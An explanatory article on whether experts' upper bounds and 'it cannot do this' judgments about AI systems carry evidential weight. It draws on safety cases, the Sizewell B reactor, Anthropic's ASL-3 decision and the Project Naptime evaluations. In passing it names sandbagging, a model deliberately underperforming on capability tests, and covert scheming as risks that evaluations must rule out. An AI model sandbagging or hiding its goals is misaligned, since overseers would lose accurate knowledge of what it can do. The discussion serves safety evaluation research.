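# Whether experts' upper bounds and "it cannot do this" judgments count as evidence when their predictions do not

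## What upper bounds and inability judgments claim, and how they differ from point estimates

Developers of advanced AI systems and outside reviewers have to decide whether a system is safe enough to use before anyone can predict well what it will do, so they ask experts for limits. An expert may give an upper bound, a value that the quantity in question does not exceed ("the yearly chance of a disaster is at most 1 in 100"), or an inability judgment, a statement that the system cannot do a given thing ("this model cannot run a research project on its own"). An inability judgment amounts to an upper bound on the system's capability. Researchers disagree about how much such statements are worth when they come from people who predict new systems poorly.

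### Safety cases and expert judgment

Upper bounds and inability judgments usually appear in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, and AI developers have begun to use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The system is assumed to be unsafe at the start, so the developer must show that it is safe. The paper's sample objective for an AI system is a probability below 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

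When a system is easy to test, statistics can supply an upper bound on its failure rate. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider software that acts only when called on, such as a nuclear reactor's protection system. If the software meets 4,602 test demands without a failure, an assessor can say with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, because software that failed that often would pass all the tests only about 1 time in 100. Showing in the same way that the chance of failure is below 1 in 10 million a year would take some 46 million years of failure-free running. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that whoever checks the results misses no failure. Somebody has to judge whether those assumptions hold, and Bishop and colleagues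 think expert judgment will inevitably remain important in such cases.

New AI systems leave more to judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systematic tests of the reliability of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) as limited and lacking standards, and warns that some faults may appear only in real use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that the most advanced AI has no equivalent of the engineering standard that tells carmakers how much checking a given level of risk calls for. Even test scores have to be interpreted by someone. In its *Risk Report* (2026) on its own systems, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a set of AI research tasks to check whether a model matched an entry-level researcher. The person who designed the tasks judged that a score of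 0.6 counted as a match.

### Why a bound is easier to get right

A point estimate gives a single best value for an unknown quantity, such as "the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000". An upper bound gives a value that the quantity does not exceed, such as "the yearly risk is at most 1 in 100". If an expert thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 1 in 50, 1 in 200, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 20,000, the point estimate is right in one of these five cases and the bound in four. If the true risk is five times the estimate, the bound still holds, but if it is twenty times the estimate, both claims are false. The bound is true whenever the estimate is exactly right, so it is at least as probable as the estimate.

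A looser bound is more likely to be true but less useful, and a bound of 100% is always true but useless. Anyone who relies on the bound "at most 1 in 100" must plan for a risk ten times the expert's best guess, and that bound is true of a system with a risk of 1 in 150 as well as one with a risk of 1 in 15,000.

An expert who believes 1 in 1,000 and states 1 in 100 is being conservative, which means choosing a figure so that any error falls on the safe side. The expert may also attach a confidence to the bound. Bishop and colleagues write this as

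Prob(P ≤ y) = 1 − x

where P is the unknown probability of failure, y is the bound and 1 − x is the confidence. The remainder, x, is the doubt: the probability, in the expert's own opinion, that the bound is false. The two numbers describe different things. The bound concerns how often the system fails, and the doubt concerns how much the expert knows about that. Developers can trade one against the other, as Barrett and colleagues note, by claiming less and claiming it with more confidence. But stating even one such pair of numbers is hard. Experts struggle to give one or two points of their own range of belief, according to Bishop and colleagues, and seldom manage the whole of it.

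The licensing of Britain's Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s depended on such a trade. The reactor's protection software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the rest of the plant then showed that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulators accepted the software on that figure. Extensive testing after the licensing supported the weaker claim with high confidence, but Bishop and colleagues say nobody had stated clearly how confident the assessors were in it, or how confident they needed to be.

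### How much a statement should move belief

A bound that is likely to be true may still tell its hearer very little. Evidential weight is how far a statement should move a reasonable person's belief, and the likelihood ratio measures it:

likelihood ratio = P(statement | claim true) ÷ P(statement | claim false)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the expert would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that the expert would make it if the claim were false. Multiplying the odds on the claim before the statement by this ratio gives the odds after it. For example, if an inspector passes 90 of every 100 sound boilers and 30 of every 100 faulty ones, the ratio for a pass is 3. If a boiler had even odds of being sound before the inspection, a pass raises those odds to 3 to 1, which is a rise in probability from 50% to 75%. If the inspector passes every boiler,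 the ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence that a boiler is sound, even if most of the boilers are.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true, is separate from evidential weight. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster whose promises of sun come true 19 times in 20, and who can therefore fairly claim 95% confidence. If the sun shines there 19 days in 20 and the forecaster predicts sun every day, the calibration is perfect but the likelihood ratio is 1. An engineer who claims 99% confidence and is right 80% of the time is badly calibrated, yet the engineer's claim is still evidence if the engineer would probably have said something different had it been false. A poor record of prediction therefore does not settle how much weight an expert's limits deserve, which depends on whether the expert would have spoken differently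 if the limit were wrong.

The weight also depends on the exact claim. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Part of the argument was that the model lacked the stealth of the most skilled humans. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show such stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. They gave these verdicts in words because they thought the underlying probabilities were too subjective to publish as main results.

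### Risk bounds, inability judgments and capability forecasts

Three claims often run together in safety cases for AI. Anthropic's report, published in February 2026, contains all of them within a few pages on the danger that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might automate research:

- **A risk bound.** The risk of a catastrophe by this route is "very low".
- **An inability judgment.** The model is not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research and development in key fields.
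- **A capability forecast.** The company asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could, within three months and with better software and tools around it, replace an entry-level researcher, with a probability above 50%. A "no" is a prediction about what people will build and how well it will work.

The risk bound does not follow from the inability judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rated the two separately in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but was uncertain whether the inability was enough to show the low risk. A model could greatly speed up AI research while humans still chose the direction of the research, and that alone might bring on the dangers Anthropic had described. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found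 a similar gap in its claim that a model would need great stealth to cause severe harm. They pointed to July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth.

A system can pose a low risk even if it is able to cause harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes arguments from control (the safeguards would stop the system) and from trustworthiness (the system could do the harm but will not) alongside arguments from inability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that showing a system can complete a task provides little evidence about when it will attempt the task or whether its surroundings would let the harm happen.

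The inability judgment is harder to separate from the forecast, because what a model can do depends on what people have built around it. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, added software or further training. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, treats it as a guard against underestimating models. Under-elicitation happens when this work is too weak, so the test measures less than the model can do. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests of dangerous capabilities assume that neither has happened. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes this as the assumption that the model is performing to the best of its abilities.

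A successful test shows that a model can do at least what the test required. Similarly, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst that could happen. An inability judgment asserts an upper bound, so to get there from test results, the expert has to argue that the testers would have found the capability if it existed. If the chance that they would have found it (the detection probability) is low, it remains unclear whether the model has the capability. A low detection probability does not prove that a capability is hidden, a point *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes about the limits of testing in general.

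Suppose better tools appear in three months and the same model, with no further training, does what it failed to do before. In one sense it had the capability all along. "It cannot do X now" is therefore incomplete until the speaker says with which tools and how much effort. "It will not do X within three months" requires the same details, plus a forecast of other people's progress. Safety cases need this forecast because they justify using a system over a period of time. Clymer and colleagues require a developer to show that the inability will last while the system learns or changes in use. Buhl and colleagues make the forecast explicit in their sample case, which allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and software, and for some further training. The case no longer holds once actual gains exceed those allowances.

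A public statement can also separate a claim about current models from a forecast. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing of November 10, 2026 that it had met its capability threshold for AI research because of expected progress and overall acceleration, rather than anything it had observed in current models. The company no longer ruled out the capability in the near future, but it did not say that its current models had it.

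### Which way the errors fall

A developer that sets an upper bound of 1 in 100 on a yearly risk when the true risk is 1 in 1,000 errs on the safe side, though it will spend too much on safeguards or hold back a useful product. Wrongly judging a model unable to help with a cyberattack is more dangerous, because the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs.

A risk bound that is too low is dangerous too, but an expert who feels unsure of the figure can keep raising it until the doubt seems tolerable. The expert cannot adjust "the model cannot do X" in the same way, because the harm in question determines X. The expert can instead add a margin by showing, for instance, that the model fails at something clearly easier than X. Otherwise the conservative course is to withhold the judgment, as developers have done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research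 Priorities* cites warnings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

A reader can therefore trust experts' generous risk bounds and still reject their inability judgments, unless the bounds depend on those judgments. For example, Anthropic called the risk from automated research very low because of the model's limited capabilities. If the company had underestimated those capabilities, its risk bound would have been too low.

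### The two positions

One position is that limits are easier to know than exact values. An expert who cannot predict what a new system will do may still understand a task well enough to judge that the system cannot do it, or understand a danger well enough to put an upper bound on the risk. On this view, such judgments keep their weight as evidence even if the expert has no predictive skill.

The other position holds that the ignorance that makes experts' predictions unreliable also makes their upper bounds and inability judgments unreliable. "It cannot do this" may be wrong because the system has capabilities that nobody has elicited, and "the risk is below this" may be wrong because the harm could come about in a way that nobody has thought of. If experts would have stated the same limit whether or not it was real, their statement is not evidence for it.

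## The case that experts can state limits without being able to predict

Safety engineers rely on this position whenever they accept a limit from someone who will not commit to an exact figure. Four arguments support it. First, a bound is a weaker claim than a prediction. Second, a system can be clearly far below a danger threshold even if nobody can say exactly where it stands. Third, an expert who cannot describe a whole probability distribution can often give one point on it. Fourth, falling back on a weaker claim is safer. Nuclear engineers were reasoning this way by the early 1990s, and in 2024 AI researchers wrote out step by step how to argue that a model cannot cause serious harm.

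### A bound leaves room for error

An expert who predicts poorly can still give reliable upper bounds by setting them far above the estimates. For example, suppose an expert's estimates of failure rates are too high as often as they are too low, and miss by more than a factor of ten about 32% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, only about 24% of the estimates fall within a factor of two of the truth. But if the expert multiplies each estimate by 100 and calls the result an upper bound, the bound holds about 98% of the time.

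Experts who disagree about an estimate can still agree on a bound. Suppose three engineers put a failure rate at 1 in 2,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200,000. At least two are wrong, but all three can accept "at most 1 in 1,000", which is probably true unless they have all overlooked the same problem. A regulator who only needs to know whether the rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 can act on their agreement without settling whose estimate is right.

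### Far below a threshold

Clymer and colleagues compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. If the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, the diamond is safe even without a guard, and nobody has to measure the infant's strength to know this. They are similarly confident that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

The argument is that an upper bound depends only on the top of the expert's range of uncertainty. A chemist who cannot say whether a model's laboratory knowledge is closer to a school pupil's or a graduate's can still say that the model falls short if the harm in question takes a specialist with years of experience. Sometimes the expert does not need a test. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) give the trivial example that GPT-2 cannot process audio,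 which follows from its architecture and training data. They warn that arguing from a missing tool or permission gets harder as systems become more autonomous, because a highly autonomous system could acquire what it lacks.

Experts can check how far a model is from a dangerous capability by testing it on easier tasks. Clymer and colleagues call this gap a margin of safety. If a series of exercises ends with an independent cyberattack on a real target, and a model manages only the simpler ones, the exercises it cannot do make up the margin. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) use a related idea in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which sets out how to argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. In their template, the developer tests at least the "easiest" routes to harm, meaning those that demand the least skill. A model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with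 anything harder.

In both approaches the experts rank tasks by difficulty, which is less demanding than predicting how a model will score, but they can still get the ranking wrong. Balesni and colleagues point out that ability at one task often does not carry over straightforwardly to related tasks, so a model might fail at something people find easy and succeed at something they find hard.

### One point on the distribution

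Engineers can seldom say how likely they think each possible failure rate is, but Bishop and colleagues show that stating their confidence in a single upper bound can be enough. If an engineer says only "I am 99% confident that the software fails less than once in 2,000 demands", an assessor can assume the worst about everything the engineer left unsaid and use Bishop and colleagues' formula to calculate a failure probability for the wider safety case.

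The assessor can also ask only about the threshold that matters for the decision. If the plant needs software that fails less than once in 1,000 demands, the assessor can ask how confident the engineer is that the software meets that requirement, without asking about the rest of the distribution. This avoids questions about the distribution's extreme tails, such as the small chance that the failure rate is far lower than anyone has claimed. Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at estimating these tails.

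Experts may be more comfortable judging whether a simple system might have no faults at all. An engineer may know that a program does very little, that its design is simple, and that others have checked parts of it mathematically. From this knowledge of the design, the engineer can reasonably say that the designers may have got it completely right. It is much harder to support the claim that a complicated program certainly contains faults but will almost never fail, because the engineer has to give a very small number for a failure rate nobody has observed.

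Experts on AI models have less knowledge of this kind. Goemans and colleagues describe the most advanced systems as opaque and able to act in an open-ended range of ways, which makes it hard to say that any safety analysis is complete.

### Sizewell B and the retreat to a weaker claim

The Sizewell B reactor had two protection systems, a primary one that ran on software and a secondary one that used simpler hardware. Engineers call this a one-out-of-two arrangement because either system can act if the other fails.

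The evidence for the software included the quality of its development process, test results, and static analysis, in which engineers examine code without running it. Even with this evidence, the industry's experts did not agree on the original figure of one failure in 10,000 demands.

The review that lowered the software requirement to 1 in 1,000 accepted the weaker figure partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for the hardware. If the two systems fail independently, software that fails once in 10,000 demands and hardware that fails once in 1,000 would fail together once in 10 million. The result is the same if the software's figure is ten times worse and the hardware's is ten times better. These hardware figures are only illustrative, and the real argument was more detailed because the hardware covered fewer functions and the two systems protected against events of differing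 frequency.

The regulators relied on qualitative evidence about the software's production and code when they accepted the weaker figure. Tests run after licensing, which were statistically representative of real operation, supported that figure. Testing the original requirement directly would have taken about 46,000 demands without a failure to claim 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence, ten times as many as for 1 in 1,000.

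This case supports the position. Experts disagreed over the stronger figure, but the regulators still made a sound decision, and the bound they accepted held up when engineers tested it. Acceptance was not automatic either, because the regulators rejected one figure before accepting another on much the same evidence. But this is a single case, and the tests do not settle whether the experts who doubted the original figure were right, since the software may have met it too.

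The weaker claim improved safety because the plant had a second protection system that could make up the difference, but the software itself was no safer. A developer that claims less for an AI model needs a similar backup, such as monitoring or restricted access, or else has to accept more risk.

Bishop and colleagues report that in some of the reasoning at Sizewell, assessors seemed to be reasonably confident that the software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so they would claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that figure as certain. This approach is appealing because the weaker claim holds even if an expert has misjudged the failure rate by a factor of five. But the weaker claim must still be one that evidence can support, as it was at Sizewell. Some flight-critical aircraft systems have to fail less than once in a billion hours, and some railway signalling less than once in a trillion.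 Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone could convincingly claim high confidence in figures like these.

### How an inability argument works

AI safety cases from 2024 apply the same reasoning to capabilities. Clymer and colleagues described the general form of an inability argument, and Goemans and colleagues applied it to cyberattacks.

The developer starts with a threat model, an account of who could use the system to do what harm. Clymer and colleagues give this job to a red team, which takes the attacker's side and lists the strategies that users, or the system itself, could follow if nothing restricted them. Goemans and colleagues describe each threat by its attacker, method and target. In their main example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.

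Testing a real attack would be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks, which are safe exercises chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out a real attack. The cyber template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a target system. For example, the model may have to identify which file contains a weakness and then which lines of code are at fault.

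The team also needs a pass mark. In the template, the model must not raise a non-expert's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice, so the developer has to know how both groups score with only internet search. Goemans and colleagues prefer to measure these scores by experiment but also allow experts to estimate them. They note that study participants may lack the motivation of real attackers and may face different practical constraints.

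Elicitation comes next. For a threat that involves skilled attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to improve the prompts, tools and training over several rounds, until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and more work brings little improvement. Clymer and colleagues put most weight on supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on worked examples of the task. If the model still fails, they regard this as strong evidence that it cannot do the task, at least by the methods shown in the examples.

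If the model scores below the pass mark, the developer concludes that it cannot carry out the threats. The conclusion depends on the following premises:

| Step | Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The team has identified the relevant threats, including the easiest | Expert judgment and earlier research |
| Threat model | The team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as real attackers or the model itself | Expert judgment |
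| Proxy tasks | A model that fails these tasks could not carry out the threats | Expert judgment or experiments |
| Proxy tasks | The pass mark separates harmless help from dangerous help | Expert judgment or experiments with people |
| Elicitation | The testers drew out the model's abilities as fully as the threat requires | Records of the testing, and expert judgment that the effort was enough |
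| Failure | The model scored below the pass mark | Measurement |
| Conclusion | The model will remain unable throughout its period of use | A forecast, supported by monitoring |

The score is the only plain measurement in the argument. Much of the rest depends on expert judgment, and Goemans and colleagues give no evidence for some steps. They assume, for example, that only the choice of tasks and the pass mark could make the proxy tasks inadequate. They also assume that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test might understate what a model can do.

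The template claims inability only for conventional cyberattacks, which experts understand from experience. Goemans and colleagues treat new kinds of attack separately, because nobody may be able to foresee them. A developer cannot test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so it has to watch for them after release, revise the safety case if they appear, and be ready to take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues concede that the harm could occur before the developer responds, and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model.

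They also judge the model against a qualitative standard rather than put a number on the risk, because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for the most advanced AI. In their view, figures would suggest a rigour that does not exist. Balesni and colleagues likewise say that numerical probabilities in such a safety case would very likely be miscalibrated. Both groups still think developers can build useful arguments from what a model cannot do.

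The template leaves a margin where the evidence may fall short. A hostile government, for example, might have private data on software weaknesses and could use it to train the model better than the testers did. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest setting the pass mark low enough that the model would still not be dangerous after some improvement of this kind. As at Sizewell, the developer makes a weaker claim than the test results alone might seem to allow.

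### Anthropic's decision to activate ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic had to choose the safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4. The company grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company's policy called for stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The staff therefore had to judge whether a model was far enough below the threshold, without having to say exactly where it stood.

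Anthropic had been able to rule out ASL-3 risks for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. In its *System Card* (2025) for the new model, it wrote that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks for Claude Opus 4". The company had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the ASL-3 threshold either, and it called the new safeguards precautionary and provisional.

Anthropic based this view partly on a test in which it gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The people without Claude scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more would add significant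 risk.

Opus 4 passed on the measured ratio alone, and every participant made critical errors. But Anthropic considered the result too close to the threshold to rule out the danger. The spread in the scores supports that caution, because both averages had a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points. At the extremes of those margins, the ratio could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below Anthropic's threshold of 27. However, Deloitte's specialists reported a substantially increased risk at certain stages of acquiring such a weapon, and several outside testers told Anthropic that the model was different in kind from any they had tested.

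Anthropic did not need to estimate the probability of an attack to make its decision. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, described the danger to TIME as something that the company's modelling suggested "might be possible" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Unnecessary safeguards would do relatively little harm. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists some of the drawbacks, including extra computing and the occasional blocking of legitimate requests. The company also kept the option of returning to the lower level if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need the safeguards.

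The same staff did rule out some dangers. They concluded that Opus 4 was well below the next threshold, which concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes, and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3. An assessor who rules out a danger for one model but cannot rule it out for another gives more information than one who clears every model, though the clearances may still be wrong. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling the danger out and scores above 80% as a sign that a model had reached the threshold. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and about 64%, in the range that called for further evaluation, so the decision to clear it relied on a judgment about all the evidence together.

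### How developers have revised the method

Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to work only for a limited time. They rated tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence about the systems of 2024, but weak evidence about much more capable ones. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the capabilities the developer was trying to rule out.

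Later safety cases therefore put more weight on other arguments. According to the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, confidence should fall as test results approach a threshold, and developers of more capable systems will also need to show that their safeguards prevent misuse. Inability still matters in those cases, because safeguards depend on the system being unable to get around them.

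By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and said that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it did not rely on that judgment alone and published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage work. Later that month it rewrote its policy around regular risk reports that cover all its deployed models and quantify their risks. The first report covers what the models can do, how people use them, how they behave and what safeguards surround them, then gives an overall assessment of each danger.

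Developers still make inability arguments, as Google DeepMind did in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the 2024 templates are better read as showing where the method began than how a leading developer now defends its most capable models.

### Acting on a 95% upper bound

Testers cannot say how close they have come to a model's best performance. Apollo Research (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wrote that the field had no principled way to measure how hard testers had tried and no way to put an upper bound on a model's capabilities by testing. A safety case that needs a guarantee that no future technique will ever draw out a dangerous capability is unlikely to get it from any amount of testing.

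One proposal is to replace the guarantee with a probabilistic bound. Forecasters would estimate the range of capabilities the model might show with better elicitation, and find the level that the model has only a 5% chance of exceeding. If this 95% upper bound crossed an agreed threshold, the developer would treat the model as dangerous, even if the best estimate was well below it.

Suppose a team spends $1 million on elicitation and a model scores 40 on a test where 70 would be dangerous. From earlier models, the team knows roughly how much scores rise with each tenfold increase in spending. It predicts that an attacker who spent $100 million would reach about 56, with a 5% chance of a score above 72. The developer adds safeguards because the upper bound of 72 is above 70, even though the best estimate is well below it. Over time, the team would compare its predictions with what people got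 out of the models, and widen its ranges if it had been too confident.

This method requires more of experts than a single statement of confidence does. They have to forecast how elicitation will improve, and the method fails if scores do not follow a stable trend. But their forecasts do not have to be accurate. A team that often misses by 15 points can still set sound bounds if it knows its errors are often that large.

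### Whether the expert has earned the confidence

All four arguments assume that the expert has good reason to be confident in the limit. The expert who multiplied each estimate by 100 produced bounds that held 98 times in 100, but only because the errors were as small as described. If misses by a factor of 100 had been as common as misses by a factor of ten were, the same bounds would have failed about 16 times in 100. Someone who heard only the bound could not tell whether the expert's errors were small or large.

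The same is true of a system that seems far below a threshold. People can dismiss the infant robber because they have long experience of infants and know what a theft involves. To dismiss a new AI model, an expert needs comparable knowledge of what the model can do and what the harm requires. Anthropic's staff lacked some of this knowledge in 2025, when they wrote that they were unsure how far the help they measured in tests would carry over to the real world, and how much practical laboratory skill mattered compared with theory.

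A single point on a distribution is only as good as the confidence attached to it, and making a weaker claim removes only some kinds of doubt. If engineers are unsure whether software fails once in 5,000 demands or once in 20,000, they can avoid that doubt by claiming only that it fails no more than once in 1,000. But if they are unsure whether their tests resemble real operation, the weaker claim may be wrong for the same reason as the stronger one. Bishop and colleagues say that doubt about assumptions is generally harder to quantify than doubt about whether there has been enough testing.

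British nuclear safety advisers took up this problem after Sizewell B. In 1998 a study group chaired by one of Bishop's co-authors recommended that regulators formally recognise the importance of confidence in their assessments. The group also discussed a rule that confidence should be as high as reasonably practicable, to match the existing rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Regulators had not adopted the confidence rule when Bishop and colleagues wrote, but the principles regulators reissued in 2006 call for independent "confidence-building", in which a team with no ties to the supplier must check the finished software and how it was produced, and the tests must be independently assessed.

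AI developers have begun to add checks of this sort. In 2025, a second team at Anthropic reviewed and criticised the findings of the team that tested Opus 4. Since April 2026, the trust that oversees Anthropic has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Goemans and colleagues recommend that outsiders examine the records of individual test runs. Such reviewers need enough access to find out whether the people who stated a limit had good reason to believe it, but they do not need to predict what a new model will do.

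## The objection that tests miss capabilities nobody has drawn out

Reviewers can check how hard testers tried to draw out a capability and still not know whether the testers tried hard enough. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that nobody can solve this problem while testers judge a model's capabilities only from its behaviour. They say tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

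### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model can do a task if at least one method gets it to do so within the stated limits on tools, time and effort. A tester who finds such a method has shown that the model can do the task, but failing to find one doesn't show that it can't, because testers can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, tools and training methods. Suppose a model breaks into a practice computer on its fortieth attempt. Testers who stopped after 39 attempts would have seen only failures, even though the model had the capability.

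Barnett and Thiergart therefore treat test results as lower bounds on what a model can do. A developer has to guard against everything the model did in tests, plus whatever else it may be able to do. A model that fails a test might pass it later with further training or a better scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work).

Weak elicitation can make a capable model fail. Testers who learn that their elicitation was poor therefore have to reconsider every failure they recorded, but they can keep every success, because poor elicitation cannot make an incapable model succeed. This makes a judgment that a present model lacks a capability weaker than a claim that it has one. Forecasts lack this asymmetry. If two people disagree about whether next year's models will be able to run a company, neither has a demonstration to point to.

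A success can also mislead, because the model may have memorised the answer, found a loophole in the test or been lucky. Success on a test may also not carry over to real work. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. It will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from the set. Testers can investigate a suspicious success by reading the record of what the model did, but the record of a failure can't show them whether a method nobody tried would have worked.

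A failure is still some evidence of inability, and it is stronger evidence the more likely the test was to reveal the capability if it existed. Barnett and Thiergart write that a failure "does not on its own provide strong evidence" that the capability is missing. This is easier to defend than their broader claim that tests cannot establish upper bounds, because testers may have other reasons to think they would have found the capability.

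### Project Naptime

Their main example, from 2024, involves CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that Meta had released. In some of the tests, a model had to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets oversized input overwrite memory that a program uses for something else. The model received the program's source code and had to reply with only the harmful input, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, scored 0.05 on average, where 1 meant complete success. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence.

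Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. Their project, Naptime, kept the same models but changed the scaffold. The new scaffold let a model reason at length, look through the code, run short programs and use a debugger, which shows what a program is doing as it runs. The model had up to 16 steps per attempt, and the scaffold checked its answers automatically. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten.

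Barnett and Thiergart report these scores as the model exploiting 5%, 71% and 100% of the flaws. The 5% and 71% are average scores that include partial credit, but the 100% does mean complete success on every task. Extra attempts alone do not explain the rise, because GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20, with only partial solutions, when Glazunov and Brand gave it 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt.

The new scaffold did little for weaker models at first. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 over 20 attempts, against 0.19 with the old prompt, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26. But the instructions had left out the need to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored as much as 0.72. A tester who had seen only the 0.26 could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability, citing the good tools and 20 attempts as evidence.

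Naptime also produced some misleading successes. In a separate set of tasks on memory errors, several programs had an unintended flaw that made them easy to crash. The researchers found the flaw by reviewing the results, as testers can when a model succeeds. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

The project showed that Meta's low scores were a poor guide to what the models could do on those tests, but not that the models were dangerous. The exercises were small and always contained a flaw to find, so Glazunov and Brand thought that models still needed substantial progress before they could make a real difference to security researchers' daily work.

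### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Naptime replaced a test that allowed no tools or reasoning, so its gains might be weak evidence about newer tests that allow both. But a similar jump occurred in December 2025 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark developers' standard scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the model with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and it scored 78%. On the official *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the run with Claude Code cost $87, while the runs that scored 42% cost more than $150 each.

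The developers also found mistakes in the grading, and correcting them raised the score to 95%. Some of the mistakes had been hard to notice when the best models scored around 20%. Opus 4.5 often solved a task by a valid method that the developers had not expected, and the automatic grader marked the solution wrong. A test can therefore understate a model's capability even after the model has shown it.

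The older Claude Opus 4.1 did worse with Claude Code, scoring 42% compared with 51% on the standard scaffold. A tester who had compared the two scaffolds on Opus 4.1 would have had good reason to choose the standard one, which later failed to show much of what Opus 4.5 could do.

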